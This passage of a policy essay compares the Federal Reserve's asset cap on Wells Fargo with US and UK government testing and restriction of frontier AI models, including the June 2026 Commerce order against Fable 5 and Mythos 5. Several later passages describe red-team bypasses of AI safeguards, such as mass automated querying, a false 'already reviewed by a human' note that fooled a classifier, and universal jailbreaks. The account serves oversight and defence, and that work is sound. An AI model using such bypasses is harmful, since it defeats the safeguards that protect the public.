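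The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) defines the limit using two figures that the company already reported every quarter. The average of its total assets over the current and previous quarters could not exceed its total assets on 31 December 2017. If assets averaged $1.90 trillion in one quarter, they could average $2.00 trillion in the next without a breach, because the average over both quarters would be $1.95 trillion. Examiners could check compliance with simple arithmetic, without having to find anything inside the bank.

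Removing the cap was much more complicated. Within 60 days the company had to submit two plans, one to make its board more effective and one to improve its control of compliance and operational risks. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had to accept both, and the company then had to "adopt and implement" them. An outside expert would review the results by 30 September 2018. The cap would end only when the San Francisco Fed was satisfied with that review and the head of supervision in Washington agreed. Ending the rest of the order required a second outside review of whether the improvements worked and would last.

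The company hired the reviewers, which gave them a reason to please it. But the San Francisco Fed had to approve the reviewers and the scope of their work, and could demand further reviews if the results left it in doubt. The Federal Reserve (2025) also made its own assessment before it lifted the cap. The reviewers added to the supervisors' own work on a huge company, but the supervisors kept the decision. Neither the announcement nor the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* describes what the reviewers found, so outsiders have to take the result largely on trust.

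### What the cap cost the bank

Estimates of the cap's cost grew as rival banks expanded. The Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018) gives the bank's own first estimate. Later estimates appear in InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020), Refinitiv (2023) and Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (February 2025).

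| Source | Estimated lost profit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Oman Observer, February 2018 | $300 million to $400 million in 2018 | The bank's plan to shrink some corporate deposits and trading assets |
| InvestmentNews, August 2020 | About $4 billion since 2018 | Growth at the industry's average rate |
| Refinitiv, January 2023 | About $6.5 billion a year | A profit of about 1 percent on the missing assets |
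| Levitt, February 2025 | More than $36 billion since 2018 | Growth in line with the bank's main rivals |

All the later figures depend on how fast Wells Fargo would have grown without the cap, and a bank in a scandal might well have grown more slowly than its rivals. The figures also leave out what the bank spent on reform. Still, even half of Levitt's figure would be six times the $3 billion settlement.

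The cap constrained Wells Fargo more in some years than in others. At the end of 2018 the company's assets were $56 billion lower than a year earlier, according to *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*, so it had room to grow. The cap mattered far more during the pandemic, when deposits poured into American banks and Wells Fargo's managers met daily to keep the company within its limit. Late in 2023 its chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said in Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* that the cap was "not a material limitation" at the time, because demand for loans was weak.

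### Reform in seven years

The bank's managers expected to satisfy the Federal Reserve by the end of 2018. Banking Dive reported that officials had not expected a long restriction either. They had an encouraging precedent from 2016, when the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from certain acquisitions and from setting up new international units because it had twice failed to produce an acceptable plan for winding itself up in a crisis. The bank submitted a satisfactory plan within months.

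This time the company had to check thousands of processes. Levitt recounts that a branch manager looking into a complaint about a customer's balance found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a closet, and that the bank had no adequate system to ensure staff processed such deposits quickly. Under Scharf, who took over in 2019, the company hired thousands of people to oversee risks and controls. Executives responsible for individual repairs had to defend them before a panel that scored the work from 1 to 100, and those who scored too low had to redo some of it.

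Another fine would probably not have produced this much work, because a bank pays a fine once, whatever it does afterwards, while the cap cost Wells Fargo more for every year it delayed. But because that cost built up over time, the pressure was weak at the start. If a year's delay costs $350 million, a bank that earns about $20 billion a year can afford it, and in the months after the order more analysts raised their ratings of Wells Fargo than lowered them. The serious overhaul came later, under a new chief executive, when the gap between the bank and its rivals had become embarrassing.

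The Federal Reserve was responsible for some of the delay. The two sides took months to agree on what "adopt and implement" meant. Banking Dive reported in 2023 that the Federal Reserve had approved the overhaul plan about two years earlier, which would be roughly three years after the order. The Federal Reserve received the outside review, due in September 2018, around September 2024. The order allowed it to add restrictions if progress was unsatisfactory. Lowering the ceiling every year might have got the managers' attention sooner, but it would also have forced the bank to turn away more customers.

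The cap's own contribution is impossible to isolate, because Wells Fargo had also replaced its leaders and was at one point under more than a dozen other regulatory orders (National Mortgage News, *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*). Critics doubted that the reform was complete. Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, opposed lifting the cap and counted five violations of money-laundering rules in ten years. Jeremy Kress, who teaches banking law at the University of Michigan, said that a bank that could not keep all of its operations in order needed closer supervision (Muccigrosso, 2025, *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*).

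The Federal Reserve removed the cap on 30 May 2025 and announced the removal on 3 June. It ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after the second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026). By then Wells Fargo had about $2.1 trillion in assets.

### What the cap cost customers

The bank kept households' deposits and gave up larger ones. In the first quarter of 2018 it pushed out $15 billion in deposits from financial institutions, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. Siddharth Vij of the University of Georgia, who co-wrote a study of the cap, told Muccigrosso that the cap reduced Wells Fargo's deposits by an amount equal to 2.2 percent of all American bank deposits, and that much of the money went to regional banks. Those customers found another bank, so they probably lost little. The regional banks took on more risk, because deposit insurance covers only a small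 part of a large company's balance and the company can withdraw the rest quickly in a panic.

Small businesses fared worse in April 2020, when the government launched $349 billion of emergency loans through the banks. Wells Fargo calculated that it could lend only $10 billion before it reached its cap. The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order*, dated 8 April, excluded these loans from the cap and required the bank to give its fees from them to the Treasury or to a non-profit organisation supporting small businesses. The change came too late for many customers, as Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million of loans when the first round of money ran out days later.

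Requiring the bank to give up the fees was a good solution because it let the bank serve the public without profiting from the exception. The episode also shows that a penalty on growth can hurt people outside the bank when a crisis makes them depend on the largest banks.

### Does ordinary supervision change what banks do?

Few banks face a growth cap. Most supervision consists of visits, questions and letters. Its effect is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest banks, so a simple comparison of closely and lightly supervised banks could make supervision look harmful. Researchers have therefore looked for banks that received more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour.

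*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the borders of the twelve Federal Reserve districts, which date from 1913, to study how supervision affects banks. A medium-sized bank may be among the largest in one district but not in another. Supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014 show that roughly the five largest banks in each district received more than twice as many hours as would be expected from their size, complexity and condition. The paper matches these banks with similar ones in other districts that were not among the largest there, and compares the two groups from 1991 to 2014.

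The closely supervised banks had about 25 percent fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their returns varied only 60 percent as much. They were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The differences were greatest when the industry was doing badly. But the result for bad loans is only weakly significant in the simplest comparison, and the method cannot show which of the supervisors' actions helped. It also leaves out the very largest banks. The largest bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets, about a twentieth of Wells Fargo's size.

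A sudden loss of supervisors gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies thrifts, savings institutions that mainly made home loans. In September 1983 the office supervising thrifts in five southern and south-western states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Texas politicians had wanted the move for decades, and it was unrelated to the thrifts' condition. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate, leaving two field agents to cover almost 500 thrifts.

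Thrifts elsewhere followed the same federal rules and kept their supervisors. Compared with those thrifts, the ones in the affected district raised the share of their assets in riskier property investments by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985. Thrifts then held capital of only about 3.5 percent of assets on average, so modest losses on the extra loans could ruin a thrift. The increase stopped in early 1986, when other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations.

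The effect also appeared when Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil, which counts against the Texas oil boom as an explanation. Nearby commercial banks with a different supervisor showed no such pattern. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), adds that the loss of oversight made failures more likely and more expensive, partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer. The study covers small lenders that had just gained new freedoms and lost almost all supervision, so it is much weaker evidence about the effect of cutting a large bank's team from 65 examiners to 50.

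In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied a milder change, the closure of OCC field offices, using old internal telephone directories to trace the offices from 1984 to 2014. Their summary of an earlier draft, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), reported that after a closure the affected banks' ratio of capital to assets fell by 3.7 percent relative to other banks in the same metropolitan area, which would take a ratio of 8 percent to about 7.7 percent. The banks lowered the ratio by paying 10 percent more in dividends, and more of them failed two to three years later.

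The OCC tended to close offices where banking activity was declining, and comparing banks in the same area only partly corrects for this. But the effect was larger where the closure lengthened the examiners' drive to the bank, which suggests that distance mattered. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, also found more risk-taking after closures, and higher failure rates in the crisis of 2008 and 2009. Both studies are evidence against the fear that local examiners are too friendly to be useful, at least for banks small enough to be supervised from a field office.

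Together these studies are good evidence that supervision restrains small and medium-sized banks. There is little such evidence for the largest banks, because there are too few of them to compare.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

American regulators have been reducing supervision and narrowing its aims. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced plans to cut the staff of its supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30 percent, to roughly 350, by the end of 2026. She wanted fewer layers of management. The thrift study gives reason to worry about these cuts, but the comparison is imperfect because the thrifts lost the examiners who visited them, while the regional Reserve Banks, not the Washington division, employ the examiners who work at the banks.

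The Federal Reserve also relaxed its rating system for large banks in November 2025. Previously, a bank rated deficient in any one of three areas (capital, liquidity, or governance and controls) lost its "well managed" status, which restricted its acquisitions and new activities. This worked like a milder, automatic version of the Wells Fargo cap. Now a bank can keep that status with one deficient rating, unless the deficiency is of the most serious kind. Bowman argued that the old system labelled financially strong banks as badly managed. Her predecessor, Michael Barr, still a governor, opposed the change because a bank with a serious weakness in one area could now count as well managed.

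New instructions published the same month told Federal Reserve examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to procedures and paperwork. The rule from the OCC and FDIC that limits matters requiring attention has a similar aim. Officials say examiners had overwhelmed banks with minor criticisms and could miss the dangers that make a bank fail. Barr warned that examiners would act too late if they had to wait until a weakness showed up in a bank's finances.

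The agencies have also stopped examining banks for reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will drive customers away. Officials consider the idea too subjective and say examiners used it to press banks into dropping lawful customers. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen replied to the OCC and FDIC in its *Comment on Proposed Rule* that examiners should be free to consider every risk to a bank.

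Wells Fargo is an awkward case for the new approach. The fees on its unauthorised accounts came to less than $3 million, a trivial sum for a bank of its size. Examiners could still criticise the bank today for breaking the law, once they knew about it. But before the scandal, they might have struggled to show that its sales targets and weak controls were likely to cause material financial harm. The damage to the bank came from the harm to its reputation and the penalties that followed. The 2018 order dealt almost entirely with governance, controls and procedures.

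The officials' complaint still has some merit. JPMorgan's examiners had so many reports and breaches to review that they overlooked the one that mattered. A shorter list of priorities might have helped, but only if it included the right item.

### Who could take the cap away

The Federal Reserve could impose the cap on its own authority, without closing the bank or persuading a jury, and the company had waived its right to challenge the order in court. The cap raised F, the penalty in the deterrence condition, without endangering depositors. If a bank expects a penalty of $36 billion, even a one-in-ten chance of detection should deter it from hiding something worth $3.6 billion. In 2018 nobody expected so large a penalty, but banks now do. Levitt reports that Citigroup's shares fell 5 percent in October 2024 after its chief executive answered vaguely when asked whether the bank had a secret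 asset cap. That month the OCC imposed an asset cap on TD Bank's American retail business, which had failed to control money laundering.

The Wells Fargo cap could still have ended early for political reasons. The order remained in force only until the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, whose members the president nominates, changed or ended it in writing. Under the original text, the San Francisco Fed and the head of supervision would decide whether to lift the cap. Warren then obtained a public promise from Jerome Powell, Yellen's successor, that the full Board would vote before lifting it. This made the decision more visible but moved it from career supervisors to political appointees.

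The Board lifted the cap four months into President Donald Trump's second term, when the administration was widely expected to loosen bank regulation. Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, had told Levitt she hoped lifting the cap would not be "a political decision". It seems not to have been purely political, since the bank had submitted its outside review before the 2024 election, and both the San Francisco Fed and the head of supervision recommended removal. A different Board might have asked for another year of evidence, which the order would also have allowed.

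## The United States: a small testing centre backed by a state that can stop a release

The Federal Reserve could both examine Wells Fargo and stop it from growing, but in American oversight of AI, the powers to examine a company and to restrict it belong to different offices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies agree to lend it and cannot order a company to do anything. The department itself has far more power. On 12 June 2026, a letter from Commerce led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from all customers within hours.

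### What the agreements give CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards and does not regulate AI companies. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements had no provision for reporting publicly on the tests.

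In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, refocused the renamed institute on national security risks and foreign models. CAISI renegotiated the two agreements to match, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The terms described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* allow CAISI to evaluate models before public release and keep studying them afterwards. Specialists from other agencies may join in, and some tests can take place in classified environments, where testers can use secret information. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

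Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A public model will usually refuse to help break into a power company's network. A tester who sees only the refusal learns that the safeguard worked on that question but little about what the model could do for someone who got round it.

The announcement leaves out much of what an inspector would want in writing. It does not say how long a test lasts, whether CAISI sees a model's weights or only its answers, what happens if CAISI finds something dangerous, or whether a company can end the arrangement when it likes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in the same month Commerce removed the section of its website about the three new agreements, without explanation.

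In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let publication continue. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) pointed out that CAISI's published work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that British government testers found, but none from CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found fewer or passed them on privately.

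### Fifteen million dollars

CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's own AI plan. The president has requested $27 million for 2027. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed an amendment to provide $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

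The think tank puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computers. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue in 2025 at more than $20 billion. At that rate, OpenAI took in the equivalent of CAISI's yearly budget in less than seven hours.

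CAISI's testers are well regarded and include Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But they depend on the companies to provide the models, allow enough time for testing, and often explain what the testers are seeing. They also depend on the White House for their jobs. In April it removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher.

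### Mythos, Fable and the June order

Anthropic announced Mythos that same month. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and agencies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. Weeks later, the agency that helps to defend the country's critical infrastructure still did not have Mythos, according to the Institute for Progress. Fable 5 is the public version of a later model, Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Its stronger safeguards block many requests about cybersecurity.

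The White House intervened in the deployment of Mythos before it had a formal process for doing so. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the model and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it. The government's influence came from the threat of worsening an already bad relationship. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and the two sides were fighting over the label in court.

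On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its new model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer would choose these partners together, and the partners may get the model before the public does.

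The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. The order does not mention CAISI, although the officials in charge must consult the head of NIST. It also says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

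### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received the Commerce letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

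The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis, but lawyers have a fairly clear idea of how it worked. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, traces the letter's authority to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company exports sensitive goods or technology. Three features of export law make this power unusually quick and broad.

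Technology includes information as well as goods. A "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so giving it to a French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office could count as an export to France. Commerce can impose the licence requirement on a single company immediately, without the usual public notice and comment, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

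Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so to be sure of obeying, it had to switch the models off for Americans as well. A company that had checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving the American ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig soon suggested, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that AI companies consider such checks.

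It is doubtful that the law reaches this far. When someone in Toronto uses Fable, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer crosses the border. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein thinks the government could argue that some answers are controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyber weapon. But to ban every answer on that basis, the government would need some evidence that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the power behind "is informed" letters is for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Anthropic complied instead of waiting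 for a court to decide.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government sent the letter as a last resort.

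Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. It had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before the launch, the US government, British testers and private firms had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked broadly.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but the government could have tested the company's comparison with GPT-5.5 and answered it in public. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. It is therefore hard to explain the order by the jailbreak alone, although Anthropic's alleged refusal to act may also have counted against the company.

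CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the letter, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer describes the decision as a struggle among Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders, in which these tests had little influence. So the evidence that triggered the order came from a company, and the government's own testers played only a minor part.

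The ban lasted eighteen days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) sets out how it ended. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the order, and the next day Fable was back in use around the world. (The European Union, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos in early June, had lost it within days.)

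### The request to OpenAI

By then the government had also delayed a model from another company. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners approved by the government. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

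Before the launch, OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, and it had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. But Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's, and that the administration was not becoming more interventionist in general. On 8 July Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light" for a broad release. The delay was short, but OpenAI had agreed to it without knowing how long it would last.

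### A framework that companies had to memorise

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials had shown companies the final text in early August at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory.

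Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on that meeting who spoke to Axios for an August *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither. During the review, the government must keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. These rules protect the developer from its inspectors, much as the IAEA's agreement lets the United States keep a sensitive reactor design on its own premises.

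Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This lets the government test roughly what the public will get, but if it finds a serious flaw, the developer has little time to fix it before the planned launch. The final text also lacked a process for companies to publicly report harm caused by their unreleased models. OpenAI had disclosed weeks earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

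The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). This is the wrong way round for safety, because a test before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities. Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

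The exemption has practical reasons. Open models have generally been less capable, and many of the best are Chinese. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which matter little to a developer in Beijing. But the gap in ability is not reliable protection. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. American developers could now complain, as West Germany and Japan did about nuclear inspections in 1967, that the burden falls on them and spares their competitors.

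Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later the government produced 132 pages that revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

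On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that the government had to supply, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

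One exemption the government claimed for the framework covers classified information. In August a White House official had defended the secrecy differently, saying that "just because things are unclassified" the government would not broadcast them to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government may have classified part of the text, or the official may have been speaking loosely. Either way, a company that was not at the August meeting cannot read the rules it is supposed to follow voluntarily.

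### Is this licensing?

Critics on the left and the right say that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The government decides which models are dangerous, who may have them early and when the public may use them. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June order set up involuntary preapproval from the start and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used the phrase "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor.

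The administration denies this. The order contains a disclaimer, and a White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. But CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed explicit government approval for which partners get their most sensitive models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

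The developers have accepted the government's demands while objecting to how it makes them. In a statement quoted by RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power and for protection against political favouritism in an essay days before the letter arrived.

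The dispute depends on what happens to a company that refuses. If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw Fable and soon after lost the right to serve foreigners. OpenAI agreed to a request and got its release in under two weeks. These two cases fit the licensing account well, but Anthropic was already in a bitter fight with the Defense Department, so its treatment may not show how the administration would treat a company it liked. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the August framework.

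"Licensing" fairly describes what Anthropic and OpenAI went through that summer, but not the position of open-weight developers or companies whose models are well behind the leaders. The word also makes the process sound fairer than it is, because an ordinary licence comes with published criteria and usually a right of appeal. Under the present arrangement, a developer that satisfies the government receives no approval document that would stop Commerce from sending it a letter the following week.

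### Information by subpoena

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, can obtain information without an agreement. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A company that ignores such a demand can face a court order.

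The FTC can obtain internal emails and incident reports that a company might never show CAISI. But it investigates after the event, and while it might examine whether a company told customers the truth about its safeguards, it does not test whether the next model can attack a power grid. The law on deception also gives companies a reason to promise less about safety, because the FTC could challenge any promise they make as deceptive.

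A subpoena could also make CAISI's work harder. If a developer gives CAISI a frank written account of a weakness, another agency may later demand it, and the Capital One case showed that such documents can be hard to keep private.

### Does the threat help the testers?

On the deterrence condition, the American government has made the penalty very large, since losing a leading model for eighteen days would hurt any developer. The penalty will make companies more open with testers only if openness makes that loss less likely.

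Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forced withdrawal would cost a company 100 and that working closely with testers costs it 5. If the company doesn't work closely with them, it expects a 20 percent chance of a forced withdrawal, an expected cost of 20. If cooperating lowers the chance to 10 percent, the expected total is 15, so the company cooperates. But if the testers' findings might themselves set off a ban, so that cooperating raises the chance to 22 percent, the total is 27 and the company does better not to cooperate. A harsher penalty would strengthen this incentive. If a withdrawal cost 200, cooperating would cost 9 more than not cooperating, up from 7.

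The Fable episode gave companies some reason to fear the second case. Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards for weeks before the launch, and this did not prevent the ban. But the disputed jailbreak came from a business partner, and CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials soon after the ban began. Anthropic may have found it easier to get its models back because it already knew the government's testers.

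OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 when asked is good evidence that government pressure can change a launch. The evidence that threats produced closer cooperation is much weaker, because most of the known cooperation came before the threats. CAISI had its five agreements before the June letter, and sources at the top AI companies told Axios in early May, for *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), that they were cooperating with the White House.

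There is also little evidence that companies have become more guarded. Semafor reported a concern within the industry that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer, but that is a prediction. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies taking part may face closer questions about their training data and model designs, but it does not say how they have answered. The simplest test would be to compare CAISI's evaluations before and after June, including how long they lasted and whether the developer had removed the safeguards. The published count of more than 40 evaluations dates from five weeks before the letter, so it leaves out any that came after.

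## The United Kingdom: expert testers with no legal right of access

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body founded in 2023, has a larger budget than CAISI, but it relies on the companies' permission to test American models. The British government cannot do to Anthropic what the US Commerce Department did in June. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that changing this would take legislation.

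### Access by promise

In autumn 2023, before hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) covered nine areas, including how the company tested its models and protected their weights. At the summit, governments and companies agreed that governments should help to test new models before and after release, but no one had to sign a binding contract.

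The companies were slow to keep the promise. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had yet to give the institute a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. But in late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results.

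In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sandle of Reuters that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company. He said the United States was the only other country with such access.

The access also became deeper. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave both institutes several versions of its models, from versions with no safeguards to versions with all of them. It also gave them scores from its classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests or answers, and internal documents listing known weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that OpenAI also shared non-public tools and details of its safeguards.

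The scores matter because a tester without them sees only whether the classifier blocked a request. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier blocks any request scoring above 0.5. If rewording a request lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.7, the classifier still blocks it, but the tester learns that the rewording helped and can try more of the same. Anthropic's account does not mention handing over weights, so this was generous grey-box access with extensive documentation.

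### What the developers get in return

AISI says it has a budget of £66 million a year, roughly six times CAISI's, and more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting strong researchers even though it pays less than private companies. It can also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, for knowledge of how hostile states attack computer networks. A developer cannot easily hire people with that knowledge.

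AISI's "red team" tests AI systems by playing the attacker. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When another system refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the team used a program to send it thousands of questions until it produced a recipe.

According to Anthropic's 2025 account, testers from the two institutes found that a request could get past an early classifier with a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They also built a "universal jailbreak", a disguise that worked for many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic decided that patching this jailbreak was not enough and redesigned the architecture of its safeguards. A company that wants good relations with governments has a motive to praise their testers, but less reason to volunteer that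 its design had failed.

AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. AISI therefore influences how models are tested even where it has no access itself.

The British government has an interest in staying friendly with developers. In February 2025 it changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and dropped its work on social harms such as bias. On the same day, Fortune (2025) reported, the government announced that it would explore using Anthropic's models, which the institute tests, in public services.

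### The test of Mythos Preview

This kind of access let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

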